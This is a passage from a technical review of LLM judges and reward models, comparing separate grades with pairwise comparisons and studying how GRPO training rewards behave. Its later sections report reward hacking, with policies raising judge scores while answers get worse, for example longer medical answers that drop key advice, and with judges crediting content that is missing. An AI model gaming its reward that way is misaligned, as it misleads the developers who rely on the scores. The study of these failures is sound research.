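The sixth area of RewardBench 2 does test the size of score differences. It contains 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every valid answer above every invalid one, and the gap between valid and invalid answers should be larger than the spread among the valid ones. If a model gives "red" a 9, "green" a 7 and "brown" a 6.5, the order is right, but the two correct answers are 2 points apart while "green" is only 0.5 points above the incorrect "brown".

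Models that are very good at ranking responses can do much worse on this test. One 4-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series scored 96.6% at picking responses that stayed on topic but 67.4% on the prompts with several valid answers. The test compares scores only within a prompt, so it can't detect a scoring scale that shifts from one prompt to the next.

Cases where people disagree can also show whether a judge exaggerates differences. If three out of four people prefer A, a calibrated judge should give A a 75% chance of being preferred. Wang, Zhang and Choi calculated accuracy on MT-Bench using only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which people were unanimous, but used all the pairs to measure the squared error between the judge's strength of preference and the human votes. With GPT-4o, the error was 0.145 for the likeliest score and 0.097 for the mean. The mean therefore also gave a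 better idea of how strongly people preferred one response, which accuracy doesn't measure.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tests whether judges give the right level as well as the right order. Its main benchmark contains recordings of AI agents using computers. In a subset called OSReward-Multi, people graded 440 successful runs on how efficient they were and how well the actions matched the user's intent. Judges rated each run 0, 0.5 or 1 on both qualities. The paper uses two measures to evaluate these ratings: macro-recall, which is the share of correct ratings at each level, averaged over the levels, and AUC, which measures how well a judge's ratings separate better runs from worse ones, whatever numbers it uses.

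| Judge | Right level (macro-recall) | Right order (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0 | 55.8 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges can tell the levels apart but calibrate their ratings badly, because they rank the levels better than they score them. The table supports this only weakly. The gaps between ranking and scoring are at most five points, Gemini 3 Flash shows none, and the two measures have different baselines. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 for ranking. The human grades for matching the user's intent had only two levels, so a judge that always gave the top rating would get a macro-recall of 50 for that quality and 33 for efficiency, or a scoring baseline of about 42 on average. GPT-5.5 is about 22 points above the scoring baseline but only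 17 above the ranking baseline.

The judges gave nearly every run the top rating for matching the user's intent, which is clearer evidence of a calibration problem. But their low AUCs suggest that better cutoffs would fix only part of the problem, because even the best judges often failed to tell a good run from a mediocre one.

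## Which is misled more, a grade or a comparison?

A judge comparing two outputs often notices differences that don't show up in its separate grades. Some of those differences, such as a confident tone, have nothing to do with quality. If comparison magnifies these too, it could mislead training more than a coarse grade would.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the style of answers while keeping their content. They had a language model rewrite answers to sound more assertive, use longer and more complex language, or flatter the user. They told it to leave factual claims unchanged, even wrong ones. In one rewrite, a wrong answer to a puzzle about bus passengers was described as "indisputable".

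Researchers had four open-weight judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, evaluate pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions. They then rewrote the losing answer in one of three styles and had the judge evaluate the pair again. They tested both comparisons, made in both orders, and absolute scores from 1 to 7. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases with comparisons, but in only 9% with absolute scores. The three styles had almost the same effect, and larger judges did no better than smaller ones.

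A changed verdict can be correct, because some users may prefer a politer answer. A second dataset avoids this problem with 400 prompts, each containing a question and three format requirements that a program can check, such as the number of paragraphs. The judges had instructions to evaluate only those requirements. When two answers both met all three, the absolute scores tied in 85 to 93% of cases and the comparisons in only 2 to 7%, although the judges could declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that earlier judges always called two identical answers a tie. Judges can evidently declare ties, but a difference in wording is often enough to make them pick a winner.

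### Robust or insensitive?

A judge that gave every answer a 5 would pass both tests. Suppose an assertive tone raises a judge's impression of an answer from 5.1 to 5.4. Both versions round to 5, but a judge comparing them would favor the assertive one. Rounding would also hide a real improvement of 0.3. Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score by averaging over the judge's probabilities, which almost never gives exact ties, so their tie rates presumably use rounded scores. Rounding may therefore explain part of the apparent robustness of grading.

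Their variable-quality test shows that insensitivity doesn't explain everything. The judges evaluated an answer that met all three requirements and one that broke one, two or three of them. Both grades and comparisons generally identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several requirements. The researchers then made only the worse answer more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, most of all when the worse answer broke just one or two requirements, while grades stayed about as accurate as before. The grades weren't merely insensitive, because they reflected the broken requirements and were largely unaffected by tone. When comparing answers, the judges gave tone too much weight relative to the requirements.

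However, breaking one of three explicit requirements is an obvious reason to lose a point on a seven-point scale. The test doesn't show whether grades would also drop for a slightly weaker argument in an otherwise good essay. It also covered only assertiveness and used two judges that are now old, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that the better format depends on the kind of pair. They tested judges on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on deceptive pairs from LLMBar, where the worse output looks good but doesn't follow the instruction.

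| Judge | Ordinary pairs, grades | Ordinary pairs, comparisons | Deceptive pairs, grades | Deceptive pairs, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

Comparisons did better than grades on ordinary pairs but worse on deceptive ones. Ties between grades may explain some of the advantage on ordinary pairs, because the researchers used the judges' stated scores there but probability-weighted scores on the deceptive pairs. On deceptive pairs, comparisons trailed grades by 16 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge but by only 2 points with GPT-4o, so the gap may be small with current judges.

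Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the worse output's flaw and still picked that output. The researchers therefore had judges assess each output separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as with grades, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed on either set.

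### Loudness and other cues in speech

Researchers can change an irrelevant cue in speech, such as loudness, without changing the words. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six models that judge the quality of recorded speech, five of which can compare two clips. They changed the loudness, wording or emotion of a clip and asked 15 people to judge some of the same pairs.

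| Comparison | Judges' preference for the first | Listeners' preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Six decibels louder vs. original | 0.578 | 0.612 |
| Richer wording vs. concise wording | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| Happy vs. neutral | 0.531 | 0.407 |
| Sad vs. neutral | 0.403 | 0.217 |

*A value of 0.5 means no preference. Ties count as half a win.*

All five judges favored the louder clip in comparisons, but their separate scores showed the effect much less clearly. SQ-LLM gave the louder and original clips identical scores. Another result suggests that this stability reflects insensitivity rather than robustness. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, UniSRM's scores hardly changed, yet its preference for the padded clip in comparisons fell to 0.069. If two seconds of silence barely change a score, a real fault such as an unnatural pause might not change it either.

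Some cues affected grades too. Emotion affected the scores of four of the five judges that could grade clips one at a time. People preferred louder clips even more strongly than the judges did, so training a judge to match human preferences wouldn't remove that bias. Huo and colleagues recommend equalizing loudness before judging, which removes that cue whether clips are graded or compared.

### Which output comes first

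Judges differ greatly in how much the order of two outputs affects their comparisons. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of choosing the first answer was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while Qwen 3 8B's was 19.2 points away from 50%.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare close pairs of similar-length summaries of 200 science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary printed next to the article. Averaging over many comparisons doesn't remove this kind of error unless the judge sees each pair in both orders.

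Allowing ties alone increased disagreement between orders in six of the eight combinations, counting cases where the judge declared a tie in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet with one layout its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. When the judges also wrote an analysis and then compared the summaries on four separate criteria, disagreement was lower than with a plain forced choice in seven of the eight combinations. But they called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases, and named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgments, so those ties could mean that the summaries were equal or that the judges missed differences.

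Verdicts on close pairs also change when a judge repeats the comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority, and for 28% of pairs the figure was above 20%. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average scores in a pair differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale with one judge and 0.36 with the other.

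The comparisons often produced a winner when the scores were almost equal. But a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so grading each answer once wouldn't have ranked them reliably either. On average, it took 11 comparisons for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that unstable verdicts matter less than they seem to. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the gap between the two hidden scores, so errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. They had six judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. On the readability pairs, Gemma-3-12B kept its verdict when the two texts were swapped for 57% of the closest quarter and 96% of the farthest quarter. Across judges and datasets, consistency on the farthest pairs correlated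 at 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, compared with 0.25 for the closest pairs.

This is reassuring for ranking texts that vary widely in quality. In GRPO, however, one policy writes the whole group, so many pairs are close in quality, and normalization can magnify small errors. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the systems being compared perform similarly.

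Grades can also have an order bias, because a judge may favor a score for where its description appears in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the descriptions for a five-point scale so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge without a position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On two datasets, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 29% and 31% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first. Changing the order of the descriptions changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. For the judges that benefited from averaging over several orders, three orders gave about two thirds of the benefit of ten.

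### Reliable rankings of systems

Comparisons look much stronger when the goal is to rank whole AI systems. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) used about 350,000 judgments to separate real differences between systems (each a model with a particular prompt configuration) from the effects of test questions, judges and chance.

Suppose one judge likes short answers more than other judges do, and system A always answers briefly. Adding test questions measures this judge's opinion of A more precisely, but the extra credit for brevity remains. Only adding other judges averages it out. If S is the variance between systems and D is the variance from judges' disagreements about particular systems, then with J judges and an unlimited number of questions,

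reliability = S / (S + D / J)

The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula. With one judge, reliability therefore has a ceiling of S / (S + D).

When judges graded MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5, the ceiling was 0.600 with a panel of nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and 0.798 with only the six current judges. D was therefore about two thirds of S with the full panel and a quarter of S with the smaller one. On matched material, the ceiling also rose from 0.623 to 0.798 when MT-Bench's own prompt, ten-point scale and reference answers replaced Anand's general instructions. The two 0.798 figures are equal by coincidence.

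For the comparison test, four judges compared each system's answers with GPT-4o-mini's, seeing each pair in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986. Judges disagreed far less about which answer was better than about what score an answer deserved. The 0.986 estimate comes from only 11 systems and 19 questions, but even the low end of its range, 0.934, is well above both MT-Bench ceilings.

A system still won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the advantage reached 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so researchers who test only one order could mistake an effect of position for progress.

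Anand's reliability measure also reflects agreement, not accuracy. If all four judges favor assertive answers, they will agree that assertive systems are better, and their shared bias will count as a real difference between systems. Anand's result is therefore compatible with Tripathi and colleagues' finding that comparisons give too much weight to style. In another of Anand's tests, on a set of summaries, using more judges and articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959 but raised the rank correlation with experts only from 0.596 to 0.710.

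The result also concerns ranking systems, not grading single outputs. A system's win rate averages over many questions, which removes much of the error in individual verdicts. A reward for one output isn't averaged this way, and all the outputs in a GRPO group come from the same system. A ceiling of 0.986 therefore doesn't show that comparisons give a policy better rewards than grades do.

### Choosing a format

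Separate grades suit tasks with explicit requirements, especially when a policy could learn to win on style. Comparisons suit outputs that are all competent and differ too slightly for grades to distinguish them. Each pair should be judged in both orders, and a developer should treat a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. The best-supported way to rank systems is to have several judges compare each system with a fixed baseline in both orders. When outputs may differ both in style and in some less visible fault, a judge can assess each one alone before comparing them, although this made GPT-4o-mini somewhat less accurate on ordinary pairs.

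These recommendations rest on experiments that mostly measured either sensitivity to quality or bias from style. A better experiment would measure both with the same judges and outputs. It would start with answers whose quality differs by known amounts, for example because the researchers planted errors of different sizes. They would then add an assertive tone to neither answer, the better one, the worse one or both. Every judge would grade the answers separately and compare them in both orders. A simple model of the results is

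judge's preference = s × quality gap + b × style gap + p × position

For comparisons, the preference is the log odds of choosing one answer. For grades, it is the difference between the unrounded mean scores. Position is 1 if that answer comes first and −1 if it comes second, and p is zero for grades. The coefficient s measures sensitivity to quality and b measures bias from style, so b / s is the quality gap that an assertive tone can offset.

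Suppose s is 2 and b is 1 for comparisons, while s is 0.4 and b is 0.2 for grades. The tone shifts the comparisons five times as much as the grades, but b/s is 0.5 for both, so the grades only look more robust. If b were 0.05 for grades, b/s would fall to 0.125, and the grades would actually be more robust.

The experiment should include quality gaps too small to change a whole-number grade, since existing tests provide the least evidence about those. It should also repeat each judgment to measure random error, and use several outputs from a single policy, because a reward model has to tell such outputs apart in training.

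## Which scores hold up when a model is trained on them?

A judge can grade a fixed set of outputs well and still make a poor reward. Training pushes the policy toward whatever raises its score, so the judge soon faces outputs unlike the ones developers tested it on. The judge may no longer distinguish between outputs, or the policy may learn to raise its score without giving better answers.

### Ties at the top and magnified noise

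GRPO provides no training signal when all the outputs in a group have the same score. The signal therefore weakens as more outputs get the top score, even if a person could still rank them. Suppose each output in a group of eight has the same independent chance of getting the top score. If that chance is 50%, all eight get it on 0.4% of prompts. At 90% this happens on 43% of prompts, and at 95% on 66%.

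Noise causes trouble when the scores are close but not equal, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which makes small gaps count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 give advantages of 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. If the judge graded the group again and swapped the highest and lowest scores, the update would reverse.

If the true quality of a group's outputs has standard deviation q, and the judge's random errors have standard deviation n, then

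correlation between advantage and true quality ≈ q / √(q² + n²)

When n is 0.05, the correlation falls from 0.97 at q = 0.2 to 0.71 at q = 0.05 and 0.20 at q = 0.01. Coarser scores would turn some of this noise into harmless ties, but they would also hide real differences.

### A reference that the policy can lose to by degrees

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, and tried two scoring schemes that failed in opposite ways. In the first, a judge marked each criterion as not satisfied (0), partly satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1), and the score reached about 1 in roughly half of cases. If those cases all fell on the same prompts, half the prompts would produce no update. If they were spread evenly across prompts, about four of every eight reports would share the top score, and training would reinforce the weakest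 of the four as much as the best.

In the second scheme, the judge compared each report with one from a teacher model and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy was still weaker than the teacher, so it lost nearly every time and its scores fell toward zero.

The final design keeps the reference report but measures how far behind it the policy is. The judge reads both reports together and gives each one 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted total then puts each report between 0 and 1, and

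relative score = policy's total / (policy's total + reference's total)

Finally, the relative score falls into one of five bands, which sets the reward. For a reference report with a total of 0.80, the results would be:

| Policy's total | Relative score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.506 | 1 |
| 0.76 | 0.487 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.467 | 0.5 |
| 0.62 | 0.437 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.407 | 0 |

Under the win-or-lose rule, the last four reports would all have received 0. The bands also keep small fluctuations in the scores from changing the reward, except near a boundary, where a tiny change moves it by 0.25. Once the policy regularly beat the reference, its reports would again tie at the top. A citation check partly prevents this by multiplying the reward by 0.75 + 0.25 × the share of citations supported by their sources. Two reports in the top band with 90% and 60% of their citations supported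 would get 0.975 and 0.90.

Xie and colleagues describe the failed schemes as preliminary attempts and didn't run a controlled comparison. They blame the first failure on the lack of a reference, but the three-level scale may also have contributed, and the final design changed both. Reinforcement learning improved the agent's reports considerably, but the reward's four main criteria come from DeepResearch Bench, one of the two benchmarks that tested report writing.

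### Tournaments against grades

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on a similar task in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to research questions on the web and write reports. It wrote eight reports per prompt, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged them against five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for that prompt. The runs differed in how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards. In the tournament runs, the judge picked the better of two reports or the best two of four, and a report earned a point each time it was picked. The tournament could be repeated with a new random draw.

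| Reward | 600 steps, training judge | 1,100 steps, training judge | 600 steps, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.1 | – | 14.1 |
| One score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 |
| One score per criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 |
| One score per criterion, each normalized separately (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| Tournaments in groups of four, one to four repeats | 42.6–50.0 | 46.0–53.6 | 38.6–43.1 |

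*Scores on DeepResearch Bench.*

The best tournament setting reached 55.1 after 1,100 steps. Yang and colleagues report this as a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but they measure it against the all-pairs result, and GDPO scored slightly higher. They also chose this setting from ten they tried, based on its benchmark score. The ten averaged 51.8, about one point above GDPO, and four scored below GDPO. Adding repeats didn't help consistently. With groups of two, three repeats gave the best result of all after 600 steps and the worst result for that group size after 1,100. Each result comes from a single training run, so much of this variation may be chance.

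The other judge, Qwen3-30B, provides better evidence because it took no part in training these policies. It scored four of the tournament policies, and all four beat every baseline. Among the baselines, the policy trained on separate criterion scores beat the one trained on a single score by 4.2 points under the training judge, but trailed it by 6.2 under Qwen3-30B. It had apparently learned to satisfy the training judge on individual criteria in ways that Qwen3-30B didn't reward. Both judges are Qwen models, though, so they may share some biases. The tournaments' advantage was much smaller on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. They scored between 51.1 and 52.5, compared with 51.7 for all pairs and 50.6 for the best grading method.

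Training also took far longer with comparisons. It took 11.5 hours on average with grades, 88.6 with all pairs and 67.8 with three tournaments per prompt. In the time the tournaments took, the judge could have graded every report several times and averaged the results, but the experiment didn't include that baseline.

The rewards also differed in how much weight they gave quality relative to format. Every report could earn an extra point for following the required format. Suppose one report in a group of eight does not earn that point, and the eight quality grades run from 0.75 to 0.85. The format point then accounts for most of the spread in rewards, and the gap between the best and worst quality grades is worth only about 0.3 in advantage. Tournament points always run from 0 to 1 within a group, so the same gap would be worth about 2. Some of the tournaments' benefit may come from this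 wider range of scores rather than from better judgments.

### MatrixReward and ArenaRL

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, tested more methods on general chat prompts, with Qwen3-8B as the policy. For each prompt, their judge compares every pair among eight responses on three to five criteria separately, which gives each response a win rate on each criterion. They give a criterion more weight if its win rates vary widely and don't duplicate another criterion's, then combine these weights with preset ones.

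The reward depends on how close a response comes to an imaginary response with the group's best result on every criterion:

reward = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from best)

Scoring each poem by its distance from the worst and best profiles is meant to stop a strong result on one criterion from fully canceling a weak result on another. In one group of eight poems, the top poem was 0.232 from the worst profile and 0.013 from the best, which gave it a reward of 0.95.

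| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| ArenaRL | 76.0 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 58.6 |
| MatrixReward using separate grades | 72.3 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 57.9 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 76.6 | 33.7 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| One score per response | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 54.8 |

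The comparison methods did best overall, but nearly all of their advantage comes from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, which measure how often a response beats a fixed rival. Rewarding win rates instead of single scores added 19.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, 6.9 on Arena-Hard v2, and 1.0 on WritingBench, which grades each response against criteria. Training a policy to win comparisons thus helped most when the test was also a comparison. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they selected responses with two kinds of reward model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the judge in training and on all four benchmarks, so some of the gains may reflect its particular preferences.

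The ArenaRL figures come from an adaptation by Shen and colleagues, which compares all pairs in both orders instead of using the seeded knockout. It beat the best of six grading methods by 2.5 points on average and had the highest WildBench score of any method, by 0.04 points. With an older policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it averaged 47.0, against 49.8 for MatrixReward and 39.9 for the best grading method. But with Qwen3-8B it trailed the plain all-pairs win rate by 3.2 points, even though both methods compare every pair. The adaptation has the judge score both responses and turns the results into ranks, so these design details seem to matter a good deal.

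The two papers' results conflict on whether tournaments beat all-pairs comparison. Tournaments did somewhat better on average in the runs by Yang and colleagues, but scored 4.0 points lower in the other paper. The papers used different tasks, policies and judges, and possibly different numbers of repeats.

MatrixReward needs 112 judge calls per group and used 2.00 billion judge tokens over the whole run. A version that gets all the criterion verdicts in one call used 0.52 billion, and the best grading method used 0.07 billion. The one-call version averaged 62.2 on the benchmarks. The elaborate reward formula seems to help. When the researchers replaced it with a weighted average of the criterion win rates, the benchmark average fell to 59.8, below the result for a single overall comparison.

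### Higher scores, worse answers

Training a policy on a sum of criteria can also make it worse, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, and the reward was the usual weighted sum over rubrics with about 30 criteria each. They then measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage uses detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness uses criteria written by physicians and never used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

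With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria. When judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94%.

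Doubao-lite, a judge from the same model family as the one used in training, mostly missed the damage, recording a fall of only 8.2 points. Before training, it passed 27.5% of all physician criteria when DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked them as unmet on the same answers. After training, that share was between 44% and 46%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can also be wrong, but it agreed with physicians almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65).

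The researchers attribute the fall to adding up the criteria scores, which lets easy criteria make up for a hard one. They edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Mentioning another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore drop the key advice, mention one more item and receive a higher reward.

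One remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point criteria: four about urgency, three about care at home and three about follow-up. Answer A misses only the emergency referral, which is one of the urgency criteria. Answer B meets all the urgency and home care criteria but none of the follow-up ones. If the score is simply the fraction of points earned, A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.7. With grouping, A loses all four urgency points and gets 0.6, while B still gets 0.7.

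| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty for changing the model | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

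*Trained models are averages of three runs.*

Grouping recovered part of the loss, and shortening the answers recovered almost none. But a single overall score from 1 to 10 for the same checklist worked as well as ProRubric. The benefit seems to come from giving no points for any criterion by itself, and it doesn't depend on requiring every criterion in a group. Similarly, in runs by Yang and colleagues, one score per report held up better under a new judge than one score per criterion.

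No version of the reward brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds points across groups, so a policy can still gain by writing more. The strong penalty kept appropriateness high mainly by preventing the policy from learning much. Ordinary fine-tuning on responses chosen as the best of six by rubric score did better than any of these rewards, raising appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Rubric scores may therefore be safer for filtering than for reinforcement learning, although the quality of those ready-made responses could also explain the difference.

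The effect also varies by subject. The researchers applied four general criteria to every subject. Training on summed criteria lowered scores on these four by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue but raised them by 16.0 in writing.

### Credit for missing content

Another weakness, besides aggregation, is that judges pass criteria that an answer doesn't meet. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still gives it credit.

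To measure how common this is, they used GPT-5.5 to delete the required content from 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, so removing the required content lowered them by only 11.1 and 25.2 percentage points more. When a model was trained with either judge, its reward rose while its scores from three stronger judges fell.

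MetaRubric has the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. A small separate model also answers factual questions using only the response, which checks whether the response contains the information.

The rubric changes during training as well. After each stage, criteria that the policy fails more often than average gain weight:

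new weight = old weight × exp(step size × (failure rate − average failure rate))

If a criterion's failure rate is 60% and the average is 40%, a step size of 1 raises its weight by about 22%. Limits keep an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one. A language model can also clarify a vague criterion, but the new wording takes effect only if it improves agreement with reference judgments and keeps the original meaning.

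Three policies trained with MetaRubric scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points higher on PubMedQA than the same policies trained with ordinary GRPO. PubMedQA has definite right answers, so these gains are stronger evidence than another rubric score would be. However, Dr. GRPO, a different training algorithm, achieved most of the gains with the original rubric, and MetaRubric led it by only 0.4 to 1.8 points. Removing the evidence checks from MetaRubric lowered scores by 1.2 points on a medical chat benchmark and 2.6 on a dental one. Each configuration had one training run.

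### Changing the whole reward system

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRS* that adjusting the criteria isn't enough. As a policy improves, a fixed scorer gives its outputs increasingly similar scores, and clearer criteria may not spread them out. Every five training steps, EvoRS has a language model examine recent outputs and their scores for such problems. The model can then propose new criteria, a different scoring method (such as a checklist or deductions for flaws) or a new way to combine the scores. The system tries each proposal on the same outputs and keeps the current reward if none is better.

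They trained Qwen3-4B separately for writing and for roleplay, with Qwen3.5-27B as the training judge. Three judges from other model families evaluated the results.

| Reward | Writing quality | Writing, reward hacking | Roleplay quality | Roleplay, reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric for each task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
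| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added from current outputs | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Adaptive rubrics for comparing pairs | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

*Reward hacking is the rate of known patterns that earn a high score without the intended behavior.*

Comparing outputs didn't reliably prevent reward hacking. On writing tasks, the pairwise method had less reward hacking than the fixed rubrics, but it had more on roleplay. Wider score gaps weren't enough either, because a useful reward also has to separate outputs for the right reasons. In roleplay, the method that added criteria had more than twice the score variance of EvoRS among outputs for the same prompt (0.0137 against 0.0063), yet it had the most reward hacking and left the policy worse than before training.

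Li and colleagues also trained a policy from scratch with the final version of the EvoRS reward. It scored 60.6 in roleplay, compared with 65.7 when the reward changed during training. Fan and Yoon found the same pattern on the medical chat benchmark, where a policy trained with their final rubric scored 9.0 and one trained with the changing rubric scored 13.0. Both results suggest that a policy needs different feedback at different stages of training. The second result is harder to interpret because the final rubric was worse than the one it was meant to improve. Ordinary GRPO with the original rubric scored 10.6.

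### What the runs leave confounded

Dr. GRPO drops GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so experiments comparing the two are relevant to noise magnification. Dr. GRPO beat GRPO in all twelve combinations of policy and benchmark that Fan and Yoon tested. But it did worse in the MatrixReward experiments (52.9 against 54.8) and in three of four comparisons by Yang and colleagues under their training judge. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats long outputs, so even a consistent result wouldn't isolate the effect of the division. The experiments also don't measure how much of each update was noise.

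The clearest evidence is that policies can exploit the reward they are trained on. The reward can rise while the answers get worse, and scores from a judge related to the training judge may hide much of the decline. Developers should therefore evaluate a policy using criteria not used in training and a judge from another model family.

It is less certain whether comparisons train better policies than grades. Comparisons usually did better in these runs, but they also used several times as much judging, often stretched the rewards over a wider range, and gained most on benchmarks that compare responses. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of judging, rescale their rewards in the same way, and have people evaluate the resulting policies both separately and side by side. In Song and colleagues' training runs with IRPM, single scores matched or beat comparisons on exam questions,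 which is a reason not to assume that comparisons would do better in such a test.
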